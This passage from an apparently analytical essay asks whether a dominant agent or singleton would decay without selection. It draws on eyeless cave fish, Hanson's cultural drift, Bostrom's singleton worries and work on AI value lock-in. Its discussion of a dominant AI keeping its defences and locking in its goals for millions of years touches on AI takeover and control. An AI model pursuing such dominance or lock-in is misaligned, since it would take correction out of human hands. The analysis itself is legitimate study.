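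Critics also doubt that escaping selection is as hard as the essay suggests. The largest powers on Earth seem to control a growing share of its resources, which may mean that unity is getting easier. A stable singleton might exist before anyone settles other stars, and empty solar systems are much alike. Some add that selection isn't always the main influence on an agent's goals, especially over a limited time. A commenter on the essay pointed out that ants thrive because they suit their surroundings, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few very intelligent ones. If so, selection would not reliably favour intelligence even where it did act.

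A more basic problem is that needing an ability is different from valuing it. The haulier needs accountants, but it doesn't have to care about accounting for its own sake. An AI that cared only about intelligence might defeat the paperclip maker in a race, but once the paperclip maker has no rivals, its goal no longer puts it at a disadvantage. The essay concedes part of this point, since it says its view would be much less comforting if a singleton could lock in a trivial goal before selection had time to act.

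Security limits what a dominant agent can choose, and the more of its resources security takes, the tighter the limit. At 1% the limit hardly matters, while at 90% the agent will behave much like one that values security above everything else. The share may depend on how the agent organises itself. If it has ten times as many parts, checking each one takes ten times as much work, but checking every pair for harmful interactions takes about a hundred times as much, since 1,000 parts form about half a million pairs and 10,000 form about 50 million. An agent might therefore choose to stay small, or to keep most of its parts from communicating directly.

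To be secure, the agent must also trust its successors. Dai's point about values that are hard to pass on could apply to departments inside a singleton. A department that skipped checks on its successors would often get results first, and the singleton might reward it with more computing power. If the singleton suppressed all such competition, it might stagnate.

This pressure needn't make agents completely indifferent to what their successors are like. Indifferent agents soon have successors that are nothing like them, so competition probably favours some intermediate degree of stability. The best degree may depend on the surroundings. Reckless agents gain most where there is plenty of unclaimed territory or a new kind of technology to exploit, and little in settled territory with mature technology, where a dominant agent might spend most of its existence. Old traits can also survive long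 competition. Humans still have features inherited from animals that lived hundreds of millions of years ago. Renewed selection could therefore change an agent's goals a good deal without erasing them.

### What happens to abilities that nothing tests

If the agent prevents all selection among its parts and descendants, biology suggests that it could lose abilities it no longer uses. Relaxed selection occurs when a trait stops mattering to survival or reproduction, so selection no longer maintains it.

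The Mexican tetra, a small freshwater fish, has eyes if it lives in surface streams, but several populations that live in dark caves have lost theirs. One explanation is that mutations that damage the eyes do no harm in the dark, so selection doesn't remove them and they accumulate by chance. Another is that fish without eyes may leave more offspring, because eyes and the brain tissue that serves them use a lot of energy and food is scarce in caves. When biologists crossed cave fish with surface fish, the cave variants they found for eye size all made the eyes smaller, which looks more like selection than chance.

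The energy-saving explanation depends on selection, because eyeless fish have to outbreed sighted ones. A lone agent has no such competitors, though it might deliberately remove an unused ability to save resources. Accidental damage could still affect it if nobody checks for it. A commenter on Berglas's essay gives the human gene for making vitamin C as an example of a useful gene lost under weak selection. Most other mammals make their own vitamin C. The ancestors of humans probably ate enough fruit not to need the gene, so a broken version could spread, and their descendants got scurvy on long sea voyages.

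Defence against rivals is the ability most exposed to this kind of loss. A dominant agent must keep it to stay dominant, but may never use it, because it has no rivals. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that an unnoticed fault disables the agent's defences. After a century without a test, the chance that they still worked would be about 13%. If the agent staged an attack on itself every year and repaired whatever failed, that chance would stay at about 98%. Stored copies of the original software would help with damage, but they wouldn't show whether old defences could stop a new kind of attack.

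### Cultural drift

Hanson argues that something similar is happening to human societies. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary on LessWrong, traces his reasoning to the biological claim that selection between species matters more for adaptation than selection within them. Hanson thinks the same is true of cultures, and that selection between them has largely stopped.

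*Our Big Oops* describes how hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones, which have largely merged into one culture that elites share worldwide. Because of wealth, health and peace, cultures hardly ever die. The world economy has been doubling in less than twenty years, so customs need to adapt quickly, and admired activists push for changes that mostly have nothing to do with adaptation. Hanson expects that with less variety, weaker selection and faster change, cultures will drift into habits that harm them.

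The risk of ruin depends heavily on the number of cultures. Suppose each culture has a 5% chance per century of adopting a ruinous custom that it never gives up. A single world culture has a 40% chance of adopting it within a thousand years. If twenty cultures chose independently, the chance that all of them adopted it over the same period would be less than one in 80 million, and the survivors could resettle the land of those that failed. A dominant agent is the extreme case because it is a population of one, so any change it makes to itself applies to the whole population at once.

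However, Hanson judges customs by whether they help a culture survive and spread, and a dominant agent could reasonably use another standard. If it chose to stop growing because it preferred astronomy, the choice would be maladaptive by Hanson's standard, but it would also be an exercise of the freedom that premise 4 describes. Drift is a failure of self-direction only if the agent would not have approved of the result. Some changes, such as a gradual loss of the ability to notice its own mistakes, would be failures by both standards.

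Bostrom raises the same worry about government. A state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its neighbours, which can invade it or take in its emigrants. Their inventions may also reach it, and their success may inspire reformers. Bostrom points out that none of this would happen to a bad singleton, so a whole civilisation would fail with it. As a remedy, he suggests in the 2005 note that a good singleton could maintain a variety of societies inside itself.

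That remedy conflicts with the usual defence against internal competition, which is to keep the agent uniform so that selection has nothing to act on. The agent needs variants to make comparisons, but those variants might compete. It could try to avoid this by treating them roughly as plant breeders treat trial plots. For example, it might let twenty isolated copies develop for a century, study the results and decide which changes to adopt, without letting any copy claim resources or reproduce. This would work as long as the copies stayed isolated and the agent judged them well.

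### Can foresight replace outside correction?

Whether a dominant agent would decay without selection depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. It would discover many factual errors without rivals, for example when a bridge collapses because the agent miscalculated its strength. Rivals are more useful for revealing missed opportunities, because an agent whose engines waste half their fuel may not realise that better ones are possible until somebody else builds one. Foresight can partly replace rivals. The agent could run research teams that don't share its assumptions or pay for attempts to break its systems, and it would have much more time for this than a company trying to beat its competitors.

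Competition does not protect an agent from mistakes about its goals. It would have bankrupted the haulier's firm for having an interest in astronomy, so an agent loses no protection for its goals when its rivals disappear. It does lose neighbours whose disagreement might show it that it has misunderstood those goals. Copies of the agent would probably share the misunderstanding.

Some researchers think foresight could be enough for an extremely long time. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed values and build institutions that very probably pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It does not claim that anyone would choose to do this, and the online version, *AGI and Lock-In*, accepts that perhaps almost no humans would want to create an institution whose goals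 they could never change. *Weak point in "most important century"*, by another supporter of the idea, lists lock-in among the weakest points of a broader argument about this century's importance and calls the main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an agent must keep its yearly risk of failure to about one in ten million. For a trillion years, the limit is about one in ten trillion. Experience can't confirm such low risks in advance. If an institution lasted 2,000 years without failing, that record alone would show with 95% confidence only that its yearly risk was below about one in 700. Anyone who claimed a lower risk for the agent, including the agent itself, would have to rely on an understanding of how it worked.
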